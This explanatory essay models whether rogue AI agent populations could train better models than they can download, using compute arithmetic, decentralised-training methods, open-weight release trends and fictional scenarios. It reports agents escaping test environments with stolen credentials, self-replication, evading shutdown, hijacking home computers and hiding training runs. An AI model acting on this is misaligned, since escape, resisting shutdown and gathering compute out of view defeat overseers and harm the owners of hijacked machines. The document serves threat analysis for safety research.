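# Whether rogue AIs could train better models than they can download

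## The choice between training a model and downloading one

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by running programs, browsing the web, sending messages or spending money. A rogue population is many copies of such agents that run, pay for themselves and spread without any human or organisation controlling them. What the agents can do depends mostly on the model they run, and a population has two obvious ways to get a better one. It could train a model on stolen, rented or volunteered computers, or it could download the best model that someone else has published. If downloading always gives the better model, the companies that publish models can limit what a rogue population can do by withholding new releases. This would no longer work if the population could train a better model than it could download.

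### Whether any rogue population exists

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of rogue AIs. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue behaviour into four types. AI agents have already done two of these, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of the environments meant to hold them. The other two, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

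In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the sceptics' reply that the agents in such incidents were working toward goals people had set. That is a fair objection to calling the agents fully rogue, but it has less bearing on whether agents could keep themselves running if they tried.

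The hard part for rogue AIs is sustaining their population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes rogue replication as agents copying themselves, securing computing power and evading shutdown until they form a population that outlives its original task. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models this growth with arithmetic from ecology. It counts only active systems that can help add more members, so copied files and idle machines are excluded. In each interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, and a successful attempt to expand adds κ new members for each existing one. The population grows only if the chance that an attempt succeeds is above μ ÷ κ. For example, if the population loses a tenth of its members per interval and a successful attempt adds half as many again, more than one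 in five attempts must succeed.

When agents work together, that chance can rise with their number, so the same agents might die out as a small group but multiply as a large one. Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy theory and make no numerical prediction from it.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test four abilities needed for replication: acquiring resources, obtaining model weights, copying onto new computers and persisting there. The five leading models they tested could do many of the parts but posed no credible threat of replicating. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, later found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole process, but only in simplified tests. Reuters reported in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate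 Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that these tests left out some security steps.

### Weights, training and scores

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights account for almost all of the difference in quality between models. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer can't recall it afterwards. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor or cut off. Open-weight models matter here because rogue AIs running on a closed model would depend on a company with strong reasons to disconnect them.

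Training sets a model's weights. It starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, which adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions or finish a job. Post-training strengthens that tendency. Developers train the model on examples of good work, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the behavior in the better attempts more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task or dataset.

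Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scored 162. Recent scores are commonly uncertain by two or three points either way, so a one-point gap between two models means very little.

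A population also has to run what it downloads. The best open-weight model available on a given day sets the "open-weight bar", and the best one that fits on the population's own hardware sets the "runnable bar", which may be lower. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 from February 2026 illustrate the difference. The larger has 397 billion parameters, which take up roughly 400 gigabytes at one byte each, and scored 147. The smaller has 35 billion, needs less than a tenth of the memory, and scored 144.

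### What a training run costs

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in units called FLOP. There is a simple rule of thumb for estimating it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

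Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained on 1 trillion tokens in 2024. The training was decentralised, meaning it ran on machines in many places joined by ordinary internet connections. At about six operations per parameter per token, it took about 6 × 10²², or 60 billion trillion, operations.

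Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule for training compute counts only those. The larger Qwen 3.5 model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time, so it takes as much compute to train as a 17-billion-parameter model but needs as much memory as a 397-billion-parameter one.

### The break-even condition

Break-even is the point at which a model the population trained itself would be more useful to it than the best one it could download. As a first approximation, a training run pays when

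C × a ÷ p > B

C is the training compute that the population can gather for the run.

The symbol a stands for the population's algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability its training methods yield per unit of compute, relative to the methods behind the best open model. It is 1 if the population trains as efficiently as that model's developers did, and 2 if the population can reach the same result with half the compute.

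Decentralised training needs p times as much compute as centralised training to produce an equally good model. This penalty arises because machines scattered across the internet can't exchange results as fast as machines in one building, and the techniques that get around this make the model somewhat worse. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation puts p at about 6 for ten thousand machines.

B is the training compute of the best open model available when the run ends. A run takes months, and other developers keep releasing models in that time, so a run can beat the best open model available when it started and still be a waste. For example, a population of rogue AIs might have set out in February 2026 to beat Z.ai's GLM-5, which scored 146 on the ECI. If it had finished in the middle of June, its model would have been competing with GLM-5.2, which scored 152.

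Suppose, for illustration, that the population gathers 10²⁴ FLOP, the penalty is 2, and the best open model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The penalty reduces the population's effective compute to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what the open model took. To train a better model, the population would need training methods more than ten times as efficient as those of the open model's developers. If it gathered ten times as much compute, it would break even by matching their efficiency.

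### Where the formula misleads

Training compute is a decent proxy for capability when other things are equal. INTELLECT-1 scored about 100 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), close to the 102 scored by a small Qwen model from around the same time. According to Epoch AI, the two models took a similar amount of compute to train.

Other things often aren't equal, though. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, with a score of 133. A month later it released R1, which scored 140. DeepSeek had made R1 by giving the same pretrained base a different post-training with much more reinforcement learning. The seven-point gain, made without a new pretraining run, was more than a year's progress at the pace that Epoch AI measured for the best models before reasoning models arrived. The quality of the training data can also affect results, as can distillation, which is training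 one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer who distils benefits from compute that somebody else paid for, which the 6 × parameters × tokens count leaves out. A population could distil from better models and do better than its C suggests, but the open model it has to beat may also owe part of its strength to distillation, in which case B understates how hard that model is to beat.

Downloading a model takes almost no computing time, whereas computers busy with training can't run agents or earn money. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The compute that went into INTELLECT-1 would therefore have let a model of the same size process about 3 trillion tokens of other work. The figure would be somewhat lower in practice, because generating text depends heavily on how fast a machine can move data in and out of memory.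 A self-trained model that is only slightly better than the downloadable one has to make up for all of that lost work before a better model appears.

How much a population loses by moving machines over to training probably depends on how secure it is. Crawley and Tanaka don't discuss training, but in their model the chance of a successful expansion rises with the work put into it, with diminishing returns. A population that is barely replacing its losses could therefore start to shrink if it moved machines to training, while a large one whose attempts nearly always succeed would lose much less. So the populations that can spare the machines for a long training run are likely to be those that have already grown well beyond what they need to survive.

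The formula also treats capability as one quantity, but a rogue population only needs a model that is good at its agents' tasks, such as earning money and keeping its machines running. A model can be better at those tasks despite scoring lower on a general index, and the ECI is a poor measure of such gains. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and Kimi K2.7 Code, a version aimed at programming, less than eight weeks later. They scored 151.0 and 150.5 respectively, so if the newer model was a real improvement for programmers, its ECI score didn't show it. A rogue population might likewise break even on its own work while remaining well short of B, although gaining such a narrow advantage seldom requires training a whole model.

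### Three options, not two

Arguments about whether rogue agents would "train their own models" often conflate two different projects, and the break-even condition applies to only one of them.

Training from scratch means starting with random weights and doing all the training, including pretraining, so the population's effective compute has to exceed the whole of B. INTELLECT-1 was trained this way, in a legitimate run with willing participants. It was an achievement in decentralised training, but when it came out in November 2024, anyone could already download Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129 to INTELLECT-1's 100.

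Continuing to train a downloaded model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, because the population starts at the open-weight bar (or the runnable bar, if its machines are small) and needs compute only for what it adds. Prime Intellect has also done this. For INTELLECT-2, it post-trained the open-weight model QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning, with more than 800 scattered machines producing the attempts the model learned from. The relevant test in such a case is whether the improvement is worth the extra compute, and for how long, rather than how C compares with B. An adaptation is specific to one set of weights, so when a better model comes out, the population has to choose between keeping its improved old model and repeating the work on the new one.

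Using a downloaded model unchanged takes no training compute. The population can put every machine to work and switch models whenever a better one appears. But it has to accept whatever habits and refusals the developer trained into the model.

The options can be combined, as in the *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the *AI 2027* forecast. Most of its rogue agents focus on making money, most of which is spent on more computing power. They can improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. When the weights of a much stronger model leak, most of the population soon switches to it. The scenario illustrates how adapting and switching could fit together, but it is fiction, not evidence. It also has about 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026, and that month has passed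 without a public report of any self-sustaining population.

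## The case that downloading always wins

Rogue AIs would have to train models while hiding from people trying to shut them down, and could lose any of their machines at any time. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as quickly as the leading AI companies, which have far more computing power and don't need to hide it. Sceptics of the rogue-AI threat conclude that AIs of roughly human ability couldn't keep up, though superintelligent ones might. Their critics answer that a slowdown at the leading companies, or the rogue AIs' own research, could narrow the gap.

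To break even, a rogue population only has to train a better model than the best one it can download, which is easier than keeping up with the leading companies. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and says this has been true for several years. But if the gap stays at six months, open models are improving as fast as closed ones, so the population would still have to match that pace.

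In the rogue-replication branch of *AI 2027*, most of the rogue AIs switch to a stronger model, Agent-2, which they can't match with fine-tuning and better scaffolding. Experts in the story reassure the public that the rogue AIs don't have the computing power to do more. Agent-2 leaks because the American and Chinese governments deploy it for cyberwarfare, and some copies rent computers from cloud providers. Someone at one provider copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month of the deployment, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2.

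The story is fiction, and it also contains an exception. In October 2027, a far more capable model, Agent-4, escapes from its developer and starts building its own successor.

Rohlf (2024) concludes in *AI Replication* that legitimate work, such as freelancing and finding software bugs for rewards, would probably pay for a rogue agent's computers and some fine-tuning, but not for training new models. Cybercrime pays much better. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, and says that a steady income of that size could in theory pay for training. So a lack of money might not stop a rogue population from training a model, but it would still need a reason to pay for a model worse than one it could download for free.

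According to this argument, a population of rogue AIs would have no reason to train its own model, because open developers pay for training and give away the result. While the population trains its model, those developers release better ones. If the population's model falls short of them, the effort is wasted, and the same machines could have been running more agents instead.

### Other developers pay for the training

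In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), it ranked third for overall intelligence in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed models. A population of rogue AIs that downloads K3 benefits from all the compute Moonshot used to train it. If the population instead trained its own model with half as much compute and equally good methods, it would spend a lot of money and get a worse model.

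Moonshot has commercial reasons for giving K3 away, whether or not rogue AIs also benefit. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Once the weights are public, other companies can run K3 on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone and helps it compete with closed American models.

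Many companies that could raise the money to train from scratch build on open models instead. Wu (2026), in *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for China's state news agency on the spread of Chinese open-weight models, gives several examples. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built two successive models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The coding companies Cognition and Cosine and the legal AI company Harvey also started from Kimi models. Thinking Machines Lab, a partial exception, didn't base its Inkling model on a Chinese one, but it largely followed the design of DeepSeek V3 and used Kimi K2.5, among other open models, to generate some of its training data. A state news agency has an interest in picking examples like these, but they show that free-riding makes sense even for companies that have investors and don't need to hide.

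Prime Intellect's history is better evidence, because the company has tried both approaches. It trained INTELLECT-1 from scratch in 2024. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the 2025 successor by downloading a pretrained base from Z.ai and doing its own post-training on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. The result beat Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base by 8% on a coding benchmark.

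Free-riding is the best argument against training from scratch. Even a competent population with plenty of compute could start from the best free model and spend its compute on improving that.

### The target rises during the run

A population with few machines might try to compensate by training for longer. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains why this works only up to a point. If a developer needs a model by a fixed date, starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits it to older chips and methods.

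Epoch AI later estimated that training methods become about 3 times as efficient each year, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35 times. Together that is a factor of about 4.05 a year, so what a developer gets out of a run lasting T years is proportional to

T ÷ 4.05^T

This is highest when T is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years, which gives Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months (uncertainty range 6.1 to 14.2 months). A longer run would produce a worse model than one started later and finished on the same date. A rogue population might be unable to replace its machines with newer ones. Only the improvement in methods would then count, and the limit would rise to about 11 months.

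A rogue population that finished an 8.6-month training run at the start of December 2026 would have started in March, before Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. Its model would now have to compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released by late November. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world, though size doesn't guarantee quality. The population would have had to plan its run without knowing anything about this competitor.

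Real developers don't seem to choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared Epoch AI's model with actual training times and found little support for the model. In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher said that large runs often took up to 90 days and other factors also affect their length, but defended the calculation as an upper limit. That limit matters here because a population short of machines has the most reason to exceed it.

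Open models would keep improving while a rogue population trained its own, but this is a smaller obstacle than having scattered machines. Moonshot's competitors also release models while Moonshot is training, and Moonshot trains anyway. Suppose a rogue population trains for 8.6 months, and an open developer starts a three-month run in time to finish on the same day. The developer would start 5.6 months later, so at Epoch AI's rate of progress its methods would be about 1.7 times as efficient, and the population would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match it. Decentralised training across ten thousand machines multiplies the compute needed by roughly another 6, so the population would need about ten times the developer's compute in total.

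### A run that falls short

A failed run can still leave something useful, because training software regularly saves the partly trained weights. Agents that lost some machines could find others and resume. They could also test a design in small runs first, which give a fair idea of how a large one will turn out, and drop the design if it looked hopeless.

Downloadable models keep improving, so the longer a rogue population delays training, the better its model has to be. Small training runs can't be used to predict what other developers will release. The main problem is that a population has little use for a model almost as good as the one it can download. A company could still sell a slightly worse model to customers who trusted it or liked its price, but a rogue population would use the better one.

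This makes a long run risky for agents that people are trying to shut down. Suppose, for illustration, that each month brings a 10% chance of a disruption that ends the run for good. The population would then complete a three-month run about 73% of the time, but an 8.6-month run only about 40% of the time, and finishing wouldn't guarantee a model worth using. Losing machines that run agents does much less damage, because the population loses only the work those machines would have done.

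### What else the machines could do

Machines that run agents can earn money to pay for more machines, so using them for training instead slows the population's growth, and the loss compounds. If a population grows by 10% a month when all its machines run agents, and by 5% a month when half of them are training, then after nine months of training it would be about a third smaller than it could have been. The new model would have to make each machine about one and a half times as productive to make up the difference.

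This assumes that additional agents have something useful to do. The rogue-replication branch of *AI 2027* predicts that growth will become difficult at some point as the population runs into bottlenecks. The agents might run out of profitable work, for instance, or new copies might mainly attract attention. The population would then give up much less by training a model, because the machines it used would otherwise be mostly idle. A large population that has stopped growing is also more likely to have enough compute for a serious attempt, which further weakens the case for downloading.

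### The premises

The free-riding and moving-target arguments both depend on open releases continuing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people have predicted a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model in January 2025, but the releases have continued. Webster also thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control.

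In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown, because open-source technologies would be approved automatically. A Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interpreted the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop open releases.

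Developers may also become more selective about which models' weights they release. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for releasing a model's weights, even for models already approved for its online service. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model that people can already download and with leading closed models, and its most capable systems will face the most scrutiny. A policy like this could delay the few models that would outperform the best open-weight model without affecting most releases.

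If releases stopped, the models already published would remain available, so the bar for training a better one would stop rising but wouldn't fall. Theft could still raise it for a rogue population, as the leak of Agent-2 does in the scenario. The argument depends on better weights from other developers continuing to reach the population, by whatever route.

The population also has to be able to run what it downloads. A comment on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* points out that open weights give weaker actors access to a model but not the computing power to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, seven times as much as the larger Qwen 3.5 model. In comments on the rogue-replication scenario in *AI 2027*, its author expects Agent-2's size to limit the rogue population to a few million copies at most.

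This lowers the bar but does little to strengthen the case for training. A population that can't run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it downloaded can't run one it trained either. It would have to train a smaller model that beats the best small model available, and open developers publish small models too. So the argument for downloading still holds if the bar is the best open-weight model the population can run, instead of the best one overall, although the population would need less compute to beat that bar.

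Finally, the argument assumes that the population wants general ability. A specialist can gain a lot by aiming for something narrower. The company Harvey spent about two months training Kimi K3 on simulated legal work, and Wu reports that the resulting model, Tenet, fully completed nearly twice as many comprehensive legal tasks as the original. But Harvey got these gains by adapting a model it had downloaded, so they don't count in favour of pretraining one.

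## The case that a rogue population could outgrow downloaded models

The case for downloading assumes that nobody can train a competitive model without a great deal of compute. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, raises the possibility that compute matters less. Segerie worries about self-replicating agents that adapt when people try to shut them down, and thinks open developers are a bit behind the leading companies in compute but not far behind in technique. If progress is limited by technique or data, a shortage of chips won't hold rogue agents back.

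### Technique as the bottleneck

Open developers have stayed only about six months behind closed ones despite having less compute, which fits this view, although distillation from stronger models may partly explain the small gap. A rogue population also wouldn't have to invent its own model design, because open ones are easy to copy. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, largely copied DeepSeek V3's.

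To outgrow downloaded models, a rogue population needs something that open developers don't have. Copying public methods only brings it level with them, and it would still need more compute than they used because decentralised training is less efficient. If compute turned out to matter very little, open developers could also build excellent models with little compute, and the population could download those.

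Segerie's account of how rogue agents would improve doesn't depend on their training better models than they can download. Answering critics, Segerie said the main driver would be the open-source community, which has strong economic reasons to find better ways of shrinking models, distilling them and running them across many machines. A population that improved this way would be relying on other people's work, much as it does when it downloads a model. Another participant in the discussion asked why agents that were good at hacking wouldn't steal the leading companies' progress. Either route could make rogue agents more dangerous even if they never trained a successor.

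### Skilled labour

One reply to Segerie's post suggests that a rogue population reasonably good at machine learning would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, whereas human AI projects never have enough skilled researchers. The population also wouldn't need human employees, who make ordinary AI projects easier to track and shut down. According to the reply, agents that could already survive on their own would need only a moderate ability to improve themselves, including by training successor models, for the situation to look "reasonably scary".

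Later work gives this argument more support than it had in 2024. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, models what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI development. Better AI would produce better software for building AI, which would produce better AI again. Forethought finds that this loop could be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The first systems to fully automate AI development might then create far more capable ones within months, even if computing power stayed the same. AI labour already seems to speed up research at one leading company, Anthropic. The evaluator METR found that the rate of progress there had roughly doubled in about a year, mostly because of AI, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026) by the blogger invertedpassion.

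Both findings concern AI doing research with a lot of hardware, which a rogue population might not have. Forethought names two obstacles to rapid progress when computing power is fixed. Researchers can run only so many experiments at once, and each new generation of models could take months to train. They might get around both obstacles, since better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. A rogue population would face the same obstacles with fewer machines.

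*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports a pessimistic estimate from leading AI researchers that if the most brilliant people in the world all worked at one frontier company but had a hundredth of its compute, they would probably make less progress than the company makes today. This is a judgement about progress at the frontier. A rogue population trying to beat an open model could start from published methods, so it would have less to discover.

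The less compute a rogue population had, the more its labour would have to achieve. Suppose an open developer trains for three months on 100,000 chips, while a rogue population trains for 8.6 months on 10,000 equally fast machines and finishes on the same day. The population carries out a little under 30% as many operations as the developer. It also incurs the sixfold penalty for decentralised training, and the developer can use newer methods because it starts later. After adjusting for both, the population's effective compute is about 3% of the developer's. To match the developer, the agents would have to make training about 35 times as efficient as it was with the public methods available when they started. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves threefold each year, and at that rate the whole field takes more than three years to achieve a 35-fold improvement. The agents would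 need to find most of these improvements before starting the run.

The rogue agents would also need an advantage in labour over the developer they were trying to beat. AI companies would have vast amounts of AI labour too, as acknowledged in the reply that raised the labour argument. If the rogue agents are running a downloaded model, open developers can use the same model for research, with better hardware and no need to hide.

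### If the leading companies slowed down

The labour argument was part of a worry about what would happen if AI companies slowed down. Its proponent agreed that rogue agents would probably struggle to keep up with companies racing ahead with far more compute. But if people decided that AI had become too dangerous and slowed its development, rogue agents might carry on and overtake the companies. The proponent guessed that quite powerful AIs at large could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

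Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He adds that progress will still seem fast. A slowdown would make it easier for a rogue population to catch up with the companies' best models, but under this proposal those models would still be improving.

Sceptics answer that a world able to slow down its AI companies could also restrain rogue agents. One sceptic compared the agents to North Korea's weapons programme. If the United States and China each feared that the other would invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons, North Korea would be a lesser problem, and if the two managed to stop racing each other, they could deal with North Korea too. Growth would also make the agents easier to catch, because an operation that spends millions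 of dollars on compute is in effect a large criminal organisation, and investigators have many ways to find one.

The proponent of the labour argument accepted that this reduces the danger but thought cutting off rogue agents completely might be much harder than slowing down companies. It could require measures that organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents that might themselves commit crimes.

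Another participant argued that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might survive even a concerted worldwide effort to shut them down, as insurgencies and hacker networks often have. But the participant would be surprised if the AIs could compete with legitimate developers who had many more GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, unless something like a slowdown or regulation held those developers back. The world could probably keep rogue agents from getting most GPUs, and their position would get worse as newer chips came under tighter control.

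These two views are compatible. Governments could prevent a useful training run without finding every copy, as long as they kept the population from gathering enough compute in time. That could be feasible even if hundreds of small groups of agents survived indefinitely.

Governments might not try to shut down rogue agents, however. A further reply pointed out that doing so everywhere would take cooperation among dozens of countries, or cyberattacks on computers in foreign ones. Its writer knew of no law in any country that prohibited autonomous AIs from existing, and thought that agents which behaved like small businesses might not alarm the public enough to provoke a crackdown. The writer saw around a 60% chance of a very cautious response in which people hunted down all autonomous AIs. A population that kept out of trouble might therefore have more time to gather machines than the sceptics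 expect.

### Surviving, keeping pace and beating open models

Three claims about a rogue population are easily confused: that it could survive, that it could keep pace with the leading closed models, and that it could train a better model than it can download. Most of the debate is about the first two, but break-even concerns only the third.

Recent public warnings have mostly been about survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an unleashed AI that copies itself across scattered datacentres and uses new funds to pay for more ambitious projects, until people may be unable to regain control. Ortutay reports Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says an AI running on outside hardware could be hard to stop because its developer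 could no longer unplug it. Other experts quoted there find a takeover of the internet far-fetched. None of these warnings depends on the agents training a new model, because a population could do everything they describe with a downloaded model, if it were good enough.

The discussion under Segerie's post is mostly about whether rogue agents could keep pace with closed models. Keeping pace affects how much harm they could do, because other AIs would be working against them. GPT-3 would have been far ahead of every other language model in 2011, but today it would be far behind the best ones. A rogue population whose model improved each year could still become less of a threat if the models that companies and governments used against it improved faster.

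Beating open models would be easier for a rogue population than keeping pace with closed ones. Open models are weaker, and the population would have to succeed only once to have a model better than any it could download, whereas keeping pace would mean training one competitive generation after another.

So a population could break even without being able to compete with the leading companies. The participant who doubted that rogue agents could compete with legitimate developers also said the argument didn't require them to obtain 5% of the world's GPUs. An open developer may have much less than 5% too. Whether the population breaks even depends on how its compute compares with the amount that developer used to train one model, after allowing for the penalty of decentralised training.

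If companies with closed models slowed down and open-weight developers didn't, rogue agents would find it easier to keep pace with closed models but no easier to train something better than they could download. A slowdown would help them beat downloadable models only if open-weight developers also slowed down, perhaps because those developers had fewer strong new models to distil from.

The agents would also gain less from beating the best open model than from beating closed ones, because they would still face stronger closed models.

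### Why rogue AIs might train successors anyway

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an AI that doesn't improve itself has no advantage over other AIs, so it can't take over the world. Downloading a model wouldn't give a rogue population that advantage, because the people trying to shut it down can download the same model. A population that wanted a model nobody else had would need to adapt one, steal one or train its own. But the post also argues that an AI can't carry out large training runs while hiding, because they would make it easier to notice. It suggests that an AI working with a power-seeking billionaire would do better. Such a partnership might ease the shortage of compute, but it would look more like an ordinary AI company than a population outside human control.

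Fictional scenarios differ on whether rogue AIs could become more powerful through training, largely because they make different assumptions about compute. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, written in preparation for the rogue-replication branch of *AI 2027*, compares four of them. In one, an AI named U3 escapes but continues to improve mainly on the computers of the company that built it. In another, an AI named Clippy takes over a billion devices and uses a highly efficient method to train a much stronger version of itself on them. In a third, an escaped AI makes demands of the US president, possibly because it needs more compute to improve. In the last, advanced AI requires enormous amounts of compute and countries have had years to prepare, so the post infers that rogue AIs there couldn't improve quickly. The AIs that improve rapidly either keep access to a company's hardware or acquire an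 extraordinary amount of hardware themselves.

In the rogue-replication branch of *AI 2027*, some early rogue AIs make a more modest attempt to improve themselves by joining online communities where they work on AI development projects alongside humans.

By contrast, Agent-4, the much stronger AI that escapes later in the story, develops Agent-5 outside its developer's datacentres. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* has it lie low while it does this, to avoid provoking extreme countermeasures such as a worldwide shutdown of GPUs. Agent-4's task is easier because the scenario assumes that it has probably done some of the work before it escapes, and that Agent-5 is a significantly smaller model than Agent-4, which reverses the usual trend toward models that need more compute.

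An escaped frontier model like Agent-4 is already better than any model it could download, so open models wouldn't help it improve. Its successor would have to outperform Agent-4 itself rather than the best open model. Downloading is therefore a much better option for a population that starts with an open model than for one that starts with a closed frontier model.

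## How much training compute a rogue population could gather

To train a successor, a rogue population needs compute, which is C in the break-even condition. It could take over home computers, pay strangers to contribute theirs, or rent chips in datacentres. Home computers are a poor source. On the assumptions below, 100,000 hijacked gaming PCs would do about as much useful training in two months as $2 million of rented datacentre time.

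### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of text to calculate how every parameter should change. The machines then average their results, all make the same change, and start on the next batch. Each machine's result has one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model, and the machines have to exchange these results at every step.

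Cables inside a datacentre can carry that much data in a moment, but home connections are far slower. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, machines training a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would need about eight days to exchange one update. A full training run takes roughly 235,000 updates, so it would last about 5,000 years.

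If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, home computers could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters this way. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, which volunteers are supposed to train together on their own computers, is about that size. The project released it with random weights, so it can't do anything yet.

### Exchanging less

The main way round the problem is to exchange updates less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which each worker (a single machine or a whole cluster) starts from the same copy of the model and trains on its own data for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The workers then average the changes in their weights and apply the average to the shared model, along with some momentum from earlier rounds. Each worker copies the updated model and starts again.

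The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight workers that exchanged updates once every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means the model predicts text better. Ordinary training with the same compute and data, but 500 times as much communication, reached 15.30. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment with an open-source version and found almost equal perplexities, 13.73 for DiLoCo and 13.68 for ordinary training. DiLoCo also still works when workers drop out or join partway through, which hijacked machines would presumably do all the time.

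Developers can also shrink the updates. Prime Intellect used 8 bits per parameter for INTELLECT-1 instead of the usual 32, and later methods use 4 or even 2. Workers can send only the largest changes and keep a record of the rest to add to later updates, so small changes still get through eventually. They can also send one part of an update while they continue training.

None of this helps machines too small to hold the model, because every DiLoCo worker needs a full copy. The alternative is to split the model across machines, so that each holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Larger models suit this better, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the computation. Pluralis Research, a decentralised training company, found a way to compress the intermediate results by up to a hundredfold. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter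 model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers.

INTELLECT-1 used only two of these methods, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit updates. Epoch AI calculates that sending 4-bit updates containing a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. A larger model also needs more training data, roughly in proportion to its size, so the run would take about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with training could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise the compute for a run like INTELLECT-1 from 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Nobody has tested all the methods together at that scale, but Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the bottleneck for decentralised training any time soon.

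### The penalty for scattering the work

The more workers there are, the less each one contributes. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 workers to 64 took eight times as much compute but only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. One reason is that the workers' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so some of their progress cancels out when it is averaged. Another is that if the total batch size stays the same, each worker gets a smaller share of the batch and makes noisier updates.

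Epoch AI puts the compute penalty at about 1.5 for eight workers and 6 for ten thousand. The second figure follows from the first if the penalty grows by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in workers, since ten thousand is about 8 to the power of 4.4, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. The same rule gives about 2.4 for a hundred workers and a little over 9 for a hundred thousand.

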